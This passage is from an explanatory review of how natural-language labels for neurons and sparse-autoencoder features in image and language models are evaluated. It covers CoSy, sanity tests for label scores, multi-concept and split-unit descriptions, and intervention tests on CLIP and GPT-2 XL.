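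Drawing all the texts at random doesn't solve this. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to two unrelated things, Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of containing no activation, and then the test can't evaluate the label. So researchers have to add activating texts on purpose, and should probably also add near misses, such as "stop" in other contexts.

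### CoSy: making pictures from the label

Image models raise a practical problem. If a method labels a neuron "kayaking at dusk", researchers may not have a collection of photographs that fit. Kopf and colleagues solve this by generating the photographs:

1. Give the label to an image generator and make a set of pictures, typically 50.
2. Run the network on the generated pictures and on a control set of real photographs, such as ImageNet's validation images.
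3. Compare the neuron's activations on the two sets.

One score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph does. It is 1 if every generated picture activates the neuron more than every control photograph, and 0.5 if the label is no better than chance. The other score, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control set.

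Generated pictures could activate a network in unnatural ways, so Kopf and colleagues compared them with real photographs of the same classes. The generated pictures activated the class neurons slightly more, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily. The researchers then tested last-layer neurons in four image classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

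The main comparison covered 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. It included INVERT, which picks the dataset label that the neuron separates best from the others. These are the average AUCs.

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
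| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN's labels agreed with people's descriptions better than earlier methods' labels did, but in this comparison they predict when a neuron is active at close to chance. Agreement with people who saw only the images that activate a neuron most may therefore be a poor guide to what the neuron does. However, the comparison may be unfair to MILAN, which often produces labels like "white areas" that an image generator can't draw well. It may also favor INVERT, which chooses its labels by maximizing AUC.

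Scores fell in the lower layers of ResNet18 for every method. Neurons there tend to respond to simple patterns, such as edges and textures, which are hard to put into words or generate from words. CLIP-Dissect has a related weakness in early layers, where it gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes.

CoSy shows only that a label is better than a random one, so a label that covers just part of what the neuron responds to can pass easily. Suppose generated pictures activate the dog-and-hydrant neuron as often as real photographs with the same label do. With the 1,000 photographs as the control set and ties counted as half, "dogs" has an AUC of 0.88 and "dogs or fire hydrants" has 0.87. "Terriers" has the highest AUC, 0.95, even though it explains only 15 of the neuron's 100 firings.

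### Which scores react to a bad label?

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 label-scoring methods for this problem. They started with a concept that fits a neuron and a set of inputs marked according to whether they contain the concept. The *missing labels* test makes the concept too narrow by removing the mark from a random half of the inputs that had it. The *extra labels* test makes it too broad by marking more inputs at random until the number of marked inputs doubles. A sensible score should fall in both tests.

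Applied to "dogs" and the dog-and-hydrant neuron, the tests give these averages.

| Score | "Dogs", as marked | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Overlap | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of photographs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. For "dogs" this is 60/110. The overlap falls both when half the dogs lose their mark and when 70 random photographs gain one. Precision doesn't change in the first case, and recall rises slightly in the second, because a few of those photographs happen to be hydrants.

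Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in eight settings, on neurons and other components of image and language models that output a single number. The next table shows how often each score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both tests, and also in simulations with neurons that match a concept perfectly.

| Score | Concept too narrow | Concept too broad | Passes |
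|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | yes |
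| F1 score | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% | yes |

(The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. The precision-recall curve shows how the two trade off at different cut-offs.)

Most failures occur because most neurons rarely fire and most concepts rarely appear. If a concept appears in one of every 10,000 images and a neuron fires on exactly those images, removing the marks from half of them raises the neuron's average activation on unmarked images from 0 to only 0.00005, so the mean activation difference barely changes. Accuracy has the same weakness. A label that fits none of the 1,000 photographs is 90% accurate for the dog-and-hydrant neuron, since the neuron is inactive on 900 of them.

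Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on activating and non-activating inputs. Detection scoring that uses equal numbers of each measures the same thing, so it probably has the same problem with labels that are too broad.

CoSy has to use scores that fail the missing labels test because it treats every control photograph as a negative example, although some will show the concept. A score that drops when annotations are missing would penalize good descriptions for this. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated inputs and recall with real inputs that activate the neuron, as Huang and colleagues did for language models. For "dogs", this would give an F1 score of 0.71, and the low recall would show that the description omits hydrants.

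The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, because a random half of the dogs is not a realistic mistake, and the results were almost identical. They also tested whether each score was higher for the correct concept than for wrong ones, using neurons with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation over all inputs did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87. Correlation on top and random inputs was only 0.66, about the same as recall.

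Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to a neuron's activations can change the similarity a lot. Adding a constant doesn't affect correlation, which is one reason to prefer it.

### Evaluations from 2026

Scoring a label over the whole range of activations requires someone to judge which inputs fit it, including inputs on which the neuron is silent. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) calculated that about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and label pays for three crowdsourced raters on each of 180 inputs. The expected error in the correlation is still around 20% to 25%, depending on the method used to combine the raters' answers. At that price, testing one label for each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer would cost about $4,500. That is affordable for comparing methods, but with this much error, a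 small difference between the scores of two labels for the same neuron means little.

Generated images are a cheaper alternative, and labelling methods have begun to use them too. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine a neuron's label over several rounds, generates images of candidate concepts. When CoSy tests a LINE label, it uses the same kind of images that helped to choose the label. A high score would still show that the label beats a random one, but an error caused by how image generators draw a concept could go unnoticed in both steps.

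Zhang and Wang question how researchers average the scores, because a plain average gives every feature the same weight even though some supply far more activation than others. They evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders trained on language models, each with thousands of features. In the median autoencoder, the ten features that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they supply more than 30%.

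The features that contribute most to the total activation were systematically harder to interpret. An autoencoder can therefore have a good average score even though its labels work worst for the most active features. Zhang and Wang propose accounting for each feature's share of the total activation. Scores for neuron labels could similarly give more weight to the neurons that contribute most to a layer's output.

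## Do several descriptions, or different components, close the gap?

Researchers have tried to fix incomplete labels by saying more about each neuron, or by breaking the network into parts that are easier to label. Both approaches help but leave most of the activity unpredicted. In one image classifier, describing neurons with about five weighted concepts instead of one raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.19 to 0.38. The predictions can explain at most the square of the correlation as a share of variance, so for a neuron with the average score, that limit rose from about 3.5% to 14%. In a model similar to CLIP, splitting units into about eight times as many parts raised the correlation for one-concept labels from 0.12 to 0.24.

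### What strong activations leave out

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the images that activate it most. They set the neurons of the ResNet-50 classifier to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The loss measures how little probability the classifier gives to the right answer. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total influence. CLIP-Dissect uses only these 100 images to choose its labels. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

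Oikarinen and Weng counted every change in the loss, however small, including changes that improved the prediction. Their result therefore need not conflict with the finding that each of CLIP's neurons matters for accuracy on fewer than 2% of images. Weak activations matter a lot for describing everything a neuron does, but perhaps less for explaining which class the model chooses.

A neuron can also respond strongly to one subject and weakly to another. Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection all leave out the dogs.

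### Combining concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by searching for logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat OR dog". For the dog-and-hydrant neuron, changing the label from "dogs" to "dogs OR fire hydrants" raises its overlap with the neuron's firings from 0.55 to 0.83, but makes the label one concept longer. INVERT also combines concepts, and *LINE* notes that the researcher sets how many.

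Logical combinations treat a neuron as either on or off. If hydrants activate the neuron only half as strongly as dogs do, a high cut-off leaves out the hydrants, while a low one includes both but loses the difference in strength. La Rosa and colleagues (2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a separate combination for each. According to Oikarinen and Weng, who were proposing a rival method, this takes 15 concepts per neuron. Spread over five logical formulas, that is a lot to read, and they find the result hard to understand.

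Their own method describes a neuron as a weighted sum. For the dog-and-hydrant neuron, it might give

predicted activation = 2 × P(dog) + 1 × P(fire hydrant)

where P is the probability that the concept is in the image. The weights show that dogs activate the neuron more strongly, without a cut-off or separate ranges. But a sum can't express that a neuron needs two things at once, such as a dog in snow, whereas a logical combination can.

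Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate the probability that each image contained each of about 8,400 concepts. They then fitted the neuron's activations over their whole range, adding one concept at a time until they had ten or until another would raise the correlation on separate validation images by less than 0.02. A different SigLIP model then predicted the neuron's activations on new images from the description alone. These are the average correlations for neurons near the end of five image classifiers.

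| Classifier and training images | CLIP-Dissect, one concept | Weighted sum | Average number of concepts in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

The extra length explains only part of the improvement. In the two vision transformers (ViTs), the score at least doubled with fewer than two concepts per neuron, so much of the gain must come from choosing better concepts. In ResNet-50, using exactly five concepts instead of exactly four raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.38, which increased the variance explained from about 13% to 14%.

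Some of the gain also comes from using related models to write and test the descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng made the predictions with CLIP instead of SigLIP, the score for ResNet-50's weighted sums fell from 0.38 to 0.30, which was still clearly better than CLIP-Dissect's score, which fell from 0.19 to 0.17.

A short description doesn't always mean that a neuron is simple. Oikarinen and Weng think the neurons in the vision transformers tend to be either very easy or very hard to interpret. Both kinds get short descriptions. Some neurons had correlations above 0.9, while for others no concept helped much, so the search stopped early.

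### Several descriptions for one neuron

A neuron's description can also be a set of sentences, each covering a different kind of input. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) builds such sets for neurons in three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, drafts explanations and splits them into single conditions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each of these up to five times, guided by how well the earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

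The neurons had 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions on average, depending on the model and layer. The average correlation with real activations rose from between 0.33 and 0.60 before the rewriting to between 0.39 and 0.66 after it. So rewriting helps, but this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having several descriptions, because both versions had the same number. Liu and colleagues give examples of single descriptions from an earlier method, but no scores for them.

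Each description is rewritten to predict activations within its own group of texts. But someone reading a new text doesn't know which group it belongs to, or whether it activates the neuron at all. To measure how complete the descriptions are as a set, researchers would need to combine them into one prediction and test it on ordinary texts as well as strongly activating ones.

Several descriptions of a neuron don't necessarily cover several concepts. One neuron in Llama has three, which cover the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for notable institutions, and any town in the world. Each is broader than the one before, so a text that mentions Rolla probably fits all three. Another neuron has six descriptions, all about programming. According to one of the first drafts, it responded to words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final six mentions calculation. If that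 draft was right, the final descriptions omit part of what the neuron responds to.

### Splitting a neuron by attention head or by input

Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining error arises because many neurons have no simple explanation. If so, describing smaller parts might work better.

In Bu and Gandelsman's study of a convolutional CLIP, a single direction captures each neuron-head pair, but some are easier to name than others. One neuron and one of its pairs both have their largest effects on pictures of routers. The neuron's three strongest words are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond", but the pair's strongest word is "routers". Another pair has its largest effects on pictures of people, but its three strongest words are "cnn", "cto" and "varsity", the last two with negative weights.

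Bu and Gandelsman found that neuron-head pairs are still polysemantic. Far more pairs than neurons have top images that closely resemble each other, but this is partly because each neuron forms a pair with dozens of heads. Keeping only the most important 20% of pairs still leaves about nine per neuron. At 64 words per pair, the length used for their examples, describing each neuron would take around 600 words.

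Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split a neuron according to which inputs from the previous layer activate it:

1. Find the places in a large set of images where the neuron is most active.
2. For each place, calculate how much each input contributes to the activation, by multiplying the input's value by its weight.
3. Group places with similar contributions. The algorithm decides how many groups there are.
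4. Create one subunit for each group. Give each weight to the subunits whose groups rely on it clearly more than the others do, or share it equally among all the subunits if there is no clear difference.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × brightness, and it responds to dogs and violins. The method might create a dog subunit, 2 × fur + 0.5 × brightness, and a violin subunit, 3 × strings + 0.5 × brightness. The two subunits always add up to the original activation.

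The sum would be just as exact if the method assigned the weights at random, so perfect reconstruction isn't evidence that the subunits make sense. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared the method with random splitting on the image model DINOv2. They gave each unit a single concept, chosen in much the same way as for Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums, and measured how well that concept predicted the unit's activations on new images. The average correlation was 0.10 for the original units, 0.13 after random splitting and 0.34 with their method.

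However, the original units in this test were probably especially hard to label. They appear to be the 768 outputs of an MLP block, which the network adds to the running vector, rather than the neurons inside the block. In a vision transformer trained to classify images, Oikarinen and Weng found that weighted sums predicted the activations of neurons inside the last MLP much better (average correlation 0.35) than they predicted the entries of the running vector (0.15).

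### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units. Pach and colleagues (2025) and Zaigrajew and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP and similar models. Bağcı and colleagues compared four kinds of sparse autoencoder with their subunits on SigLIP2, a newer model that, like CLIP, matches images and text.

| Components of SigLIP2 | Variance recovered | Classification accuracy | Coherence of top images | Correlation with one-concept prediction |
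|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 100% | 78.1% | 35 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 93.7% | 77.7% | 45 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 93.8% | 77.7% | 44 | 0.13 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 77.5% | 74.5% | 37 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 95.6% | 77.9% | 56 | 0.23 |
| DUNE subunits | 100% | 78.1% | 68 | 0.24 |

(The autoencoders differ in how they choose and train their features. Coherence measures how similar the images that most activate a component look to SigLIP2 itself, on a scale up to 100.)

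The matching pursuit autoencoder loses little of the original activation, and its features are about as easy to label as the DUNE subunits. Three image-and-text chat models judged its features' top images to be more coherent than those of DUNE's subunits. The other autoencoders' features were little easier to label than the original units, and the archetypal autoencoder's were harder.

The ranking changes from model to model. On ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional image model, splitting units with DUNE barely raised the correlation (from 0.182 to 0.185). The four autoencoders reached between 0.19 and 0.33, but they recovered only 74% to 85% of the variance.

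Training the same kind of autoencoder twice can also produce different features. On DINOv2, features from two runs of the Matryoshka autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.51 after the researchers paired them as closely as possible. The archetypal autoencoder, designed to be more stable, scored 0.87, and DUNE scored 0.92. If a feature appears in only one run, its label may describe that autoencoder as much as the model.

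### Two sources of loss

Describing a model with labelled features can lose information at two steps. The features may not reproduce the original activations, and the labels may not predict when the features are active. Reporting only one of these losses can be very misleading. In the comparison on DINOv2, one autoencoder recovered 99.97% of the variance, but one-concept labels predicted its features with a correlation of only 0.08, worse than for the original units. The three chat models rated another method's components the most coherent, but those components recovered only 57% of the variance.

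A high coherence score shows at most that the images that activate a component most strongly have something in common that a label could name. The score doesn't involve a label, so it can't show that a particular label is right.

When a paper does report both losses, multiplying the shares that remain can give the wrong answer. If the features recover 90% of the variance and the labels explain 60% of the features' activity on average, the labelled features do not necessarily explain 54% of the original variance. The invented figures below show why. The model's activation has a total variance of 100, and there are only two features.

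| | Variance | Share the label explains, case 1 | Share the label explains, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 80 | 30% | 90% |
| Feature B | 10 | 90% | 30% |
| Not reconstructed | 10 | none | none |
| Plain average over the two labels | | 60% | 60% |
| Share of the original explained | | 33% | 75% |

Both cases have the same 90% reconstruction and 60% average, but the labels explain 33% of the original when the good label belongs to the small feature and 75% when it belongs to the large one. Zhang and Wang found that in language models, the features that contribute most are harder to interpret, which is closer to the 33% case.

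The table applies to two features that point in unrelated directions and have independent errors. In practice, label errors can cancel or add up. Suppose two subunits of the same neuron each have a label error with a variance of 10. The error in their sum has a variance of 20 if the errors are independent, 40 if they are always equal, and 0 if they are always equal and opposite.

A label's error can even offset an error in the reconstruction. Suppose the model's activation responds to all dogs, but an autoencoder's feature fires only on large ones. The label "dogs" wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on small dogs, which lowers its score in a test of the feature. But that mistake brings the prediction closer to the model's original activation.

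It would be safer to measure the total loss directly, by predicting every feature's activation from its label, adding up the results and comparing the sum with the original activation. Bağcı and colleagues instead report the two losses separately.

Oikarinen and Weng replaced the activation of single neurons in ResNet-50 with the value predicted from each neuron's description, and measured how much the classifier's loss changed. A score of 1 means the loss didn't change, and 0 means it changed as much as when the neuron's activation is fixed at its average. The weighted sums averaged 0.07, and CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.02.

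### When a longer description stops being a summary

A description could be complete without being useful, for example if it listed every photograph in the test set with the neuron's activation on each one. The network's weights are also a complete description, about 3,000 numbers for one of DINOv2's units. A description in words is useful only if it is much shorter than these and still helps people predict what the neuron does on new images.

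Oikarinen and Weng's stopping rule applies this idea by requiring each additional concept to improve predictions on images not used to choose its weight. The threshold of 0.02 is arbitrary, and a lower one would give longer descriptions. Even at this threshold, describing the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last block takes about 9,600 weighted concepts. Reading them all would be impractical, but someone interested in one neuron needs only about five on average.

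The number of descriptions that apply at once therefore matters to a reader. Most of the autoencoders in the comparison aim for about 20 active features at each position in the image, out of roughly 6,000, and a person can look up 20 labels. DUNE produces a similar total number of subunits, but most of them are at least slightly active on any input, and some have negative activations. Its reconstruction is exact only if all the subunits are included, so the reader doesn't get the short list that makes a sparse autoencoder usable.

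Zhang and Wang list five requirements for a good set of features. One is that few features are active on each input, since nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms even if every term were clear. They also require that the features cover all the concepts that matter, and that each feature stand for a single concept, with no duplicates. These requirements limit how far it makes sense to split a model, because too few features leave some concepts missing or sharing a feature, while too many include duplicates or features that never fire.

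Shortening the list of active features may also put more weight on vague labels. Among the language-model autoencoders that Zhang and Wang tested, those with fewer active features per input tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few dominant features. For GPT-2 Small, this was true in 17 of 18 combinations of autoencoder type and size. The dominant features are also the hardest to interpret.

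Splitting a neuron more finely is also hard to justify when a single description already seems to work. Bağcı and colleagues split one neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, into 24 subunits. A single explanation of the original neuron had scored 0.93 at predicting whether new texts would activate it. The neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, so the explanation may have scored well by being broad. The 24 labels would be useful if they predicted differences in activation that the single explanation misses, but testing only whether the neuron is active wouldn't show this.

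## Do descriptions predict what happens when a component is changed?

Some descriptions correctly predict what happens when a component is changed. When researchers removed the attention heads they had labelled with locations, CLIP relied less on the background to classify birds, as the labels implied. But when researchers used GPT-4's labels to choose neurons in a language model, changing those neurons mostly had no more effect than changing neurons picked at random. In the strictest test, researchers replace components with what their descriptions predict and check whether the model still behaves the same way. Text descriptions alone have not passed this test in the published tests on CLIP, ResNet-50 and GPT-2 XL.

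### What an intervention adds

A label can predict every firing of a neuron and still be wrong about what the neuron contributes. Suppose "dogs or fire hydrants" perfectly predicted when the dog-and-hydrant neuron fires. The neuron would fire on the same images whether later layers used it to recognise dogs and hydrants or to detect pavements, where both are common. The same would be true if later layers ignored it because other neurons carry the same information.

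To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene by changing the neuron's activation while leaving the input alone. For example, they could give CLIP a photograph of an empty beach and set the neuron to the value it has on a photograph of a hydrant. The label also describes what the neuron contributes to the output if CLIP's score for "a fire hydrant" rises, but not if the score for "a city street" rises instead.

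Researchers can also remove a component's contribution or amplify it. Removal may change little because other components compensate (self-repair), and amplification may push the component well beyond its normal range. Replacing the component's value with one from another input avoids extreme values, but it tests the description only if the description implies a definite change in the output.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

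Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL both by observing the neurons and by changing them. For the observational test, they randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing 20 words or phrases that fit each label, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label.

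Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons didn't fire on about a third of the examples that fit their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so the labels missed half of what made the neurons fire. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The labels still contained information, since the correct pairs of labels and neurons had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero for random pairs. Among these neurons, higher simulation scores didn't go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though the simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation.

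For the intervention test, the researchers gave the model a task that depends on the concept in the label. For example, GPT-2 XL might read "The year after 2023 is" while the researchers set a neuron to the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". The model should answer 2001 if the neuron carries the year. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

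A single neuron rarely represents a concept alone, so Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar labels. They chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that together cover about 80,000 labels. Their test tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each task they ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's confidence that the label applied, by how closely each neuron's activity tracked the concept, and at random. They then swapped the values of the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to all of them, and counted how often the model gave the answer the swap should produce.

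The neurons whose activity tracked the concept had by far the largest effect. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons chosen using labels about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than those chosen by activity. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as expected.

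The labels probably failed mainly because they picked out the wrong neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that they describe inputs well but effects badly. Neurons that did track a concept often affected the output. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues say the labels' failure isn't surprising given the low precision and recall. The ranking by activity also had an advantage, because the researchers calculated it from the test inputs.

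Vague labels make intervention tests harder to design. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain "related to". It isn't clear from a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" which answers should change if someone swaps the neuron's value. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English. Labels written by newer models might do better on both tests.

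### Removing location heads from CLIP

The best-known intervention on labelled parts of CLIP uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on new backgrounds. Each bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and each background shows water or land, which makes four groups. A model that relies on the background will do badly on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the four groups.

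Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) read TextSpan's texts for each head and assigned the heads roles by hand. They then replaced the direct effect of every "geolocation" or "image-location" head with the average. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

| Model | Worst group, unchanged | Best of five random removals | Location heads removed | All images, unchanged | All images, location heads removed |
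|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

The gain for ViT-L-14 is 25.2 points, but the best random removal also gained 10 points. For ViT-H-14, the largest model, the gain is only 6.1 points, so the labels seem much less useful there.

Worst-group accuracy is a rather indirect measure of what the labels predict, though. If the heads carry information about location, removing them should make the background matter less. The next table checks this more directly, using the results for the separate groups to show how many points of accuracy each model loses when a bird appears on the "wrong" background.

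| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | Landbirds, before | Landbirds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 22.6 | −1.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 26.9 | 14.3 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 10.1 |

The loss shrank in every case, and in ViT-H-14 it shrank by 13.6 points for waterbirds and 15.3 for landbirds, so the labels seem to have worked for that model too. ViT-H-14's worst-group accuracy stayed low partly because the model is bad at recognising waterbirds on any background. It correctly identified only 69.8% of waterbirds over water, and removing the heads lowered this to 62.3%.

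The background still mattered in five of the six cases, so the labelled heads don't account for all of its influence. Some of the remaining influence may come from heads whose texts don't mention places, or from components outside the last four layers.

The experiment supports the role names for the heads as a group, but not the individual texts. Removing a head can't show whether "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" describes it better than a text naming another city. The result also depends on who assigns the roles, since many lists mix places with other things. A stricter comparison would remove the same number of late heads with a different clear role, such as color or texture. If that reduced the influence of the background just as much, the location labels would explain little of the effect.

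### Pictures that mislead CLIP

Researchers can also test a description by changing the picture. If the texts describing a neuron include something unrelated to the class that the neuron supports, adding that thing to a picture should push CLIP towards that class. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make pictures of one kind of object that also contained things suggested by the neuron descriptions. CLIP then had to choose between the right class and one specific wrong class.

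The table shows how many pictures out of 100 misled CLIP, averaged over three repeats. The comparisons used random neurons, descriptions based on the neurons' indirect effects, or the words whose vectors best matched the difference between the two classes.

| Picture of → mistaken for | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Neuron descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
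| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The neuron descriptions did best on every task, but some of the differences are uncertain. For birds mistaken for frogs, they beat similar words by only 3 points, while the standard deviation over the three repeats was 4.5 for the neuron descriptions and 2.9 for similar words. The results for dogs and for ships mistaken for trucks are much clearer. The researchers also removed unsuitable pictures by hand, such as those that contained the wrong class.

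These low success rates are weak evidence against the descriptions, because each picture still contained the real object, which CLIP is good at recognising, and the image generator sometimes left out things it was asked to include. The comparison with similar words is more informative, and suggests that the neurons' lists contain information about CLIP's mistakes that isn't obvious from the class names.

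The test is still less direct than changing a neuron. An unusual object in a picture affects thousands of neurons at once, so we can't tell which of them caused a mistake. The lists together could identify objects that confuse CLIP even if each list is inaccurate about its own neuron.

### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

The lists of texts for CLIP's heads and neurons describe what these components add to the image vector, but most labels for language models describe the inputs that activate a component. Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two methods that use little compute to label components by their effect on the model's output. They tested these methods on neurons and sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 Small.

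One method, VocabProj, needs only the weights. A language model ends by multiplying its final vector by a matrix U to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. VocabProj applies the same step directly to the feature's own vector v:

token scores = U × LayerNorm(v)

GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts with and without the feature amplified, and uses the tokens whose scores change most. TokenChange therefore includes the feature's effect on later layers, which VocabProj leaves out.

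Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a description against inputs by having Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. They tested it against outputs by amplifying the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then doing the same with two random features. A judge model read the description and picked which of the three sets of continuations fit it best, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

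Labels based on inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall. For Gemma-2, it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. So labels written only from activating texts tend to miss how a feature affects the output, and that information is fairly easy to get.

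Even so, scores on the output test reached only about 66% for features of the running vectors and 45% to 50% for MLP features. The test is not demanding, since the judge had to choose between just three sets, two of them from random features. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy. They suggest that MLP features are harder to test because each MLP layer changes the running vector only gradually.

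They also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the description based on outputs was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. For one of these features, the activating texts suggested notable places, organisations and events, while the output tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose.

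Output-based descriptions can also cover "dead" features, which never fire on the texts researchers have collected. These make up to 29% of the features in some of Gemma-2's autoencoders. Using prompts based on the output tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the running vectors, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. This is weaker support for the descriptions than it seems, because only about 12% of the revived features responded to a sentence written from a description. Most responded to a prompt containing only the start-of-text marker and one sampled token.

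Labels that predict inputs well may not predict effects well. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score in the 2024 work that introduced detection scoring. Choosing labels by their input scores alone might therefore produce worse descriptions of what the features do.

### Letting an agent run the experiments

Most labelling methods produce a label once, from a fixed set of evidence. MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an AI agent that repeatedly designs and runs experiments on a component before settling on a description. If the top images for the dog-and-hydrant neuron were all of dogs, an agent could try images of other things found on pavements and discover the hydrants. These experiments change the image, so they test when the neuron fires. To test how the neuron affects the output, the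 agent would have to change the neuron's activation.

Experiments take a lot of resources to run. *AnyBottle* (2026), a paper on building classifiers from a small number of named concepts, describes MAIA as impractical for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features, but feasible once a researcher has narrowed the features down to a handful.

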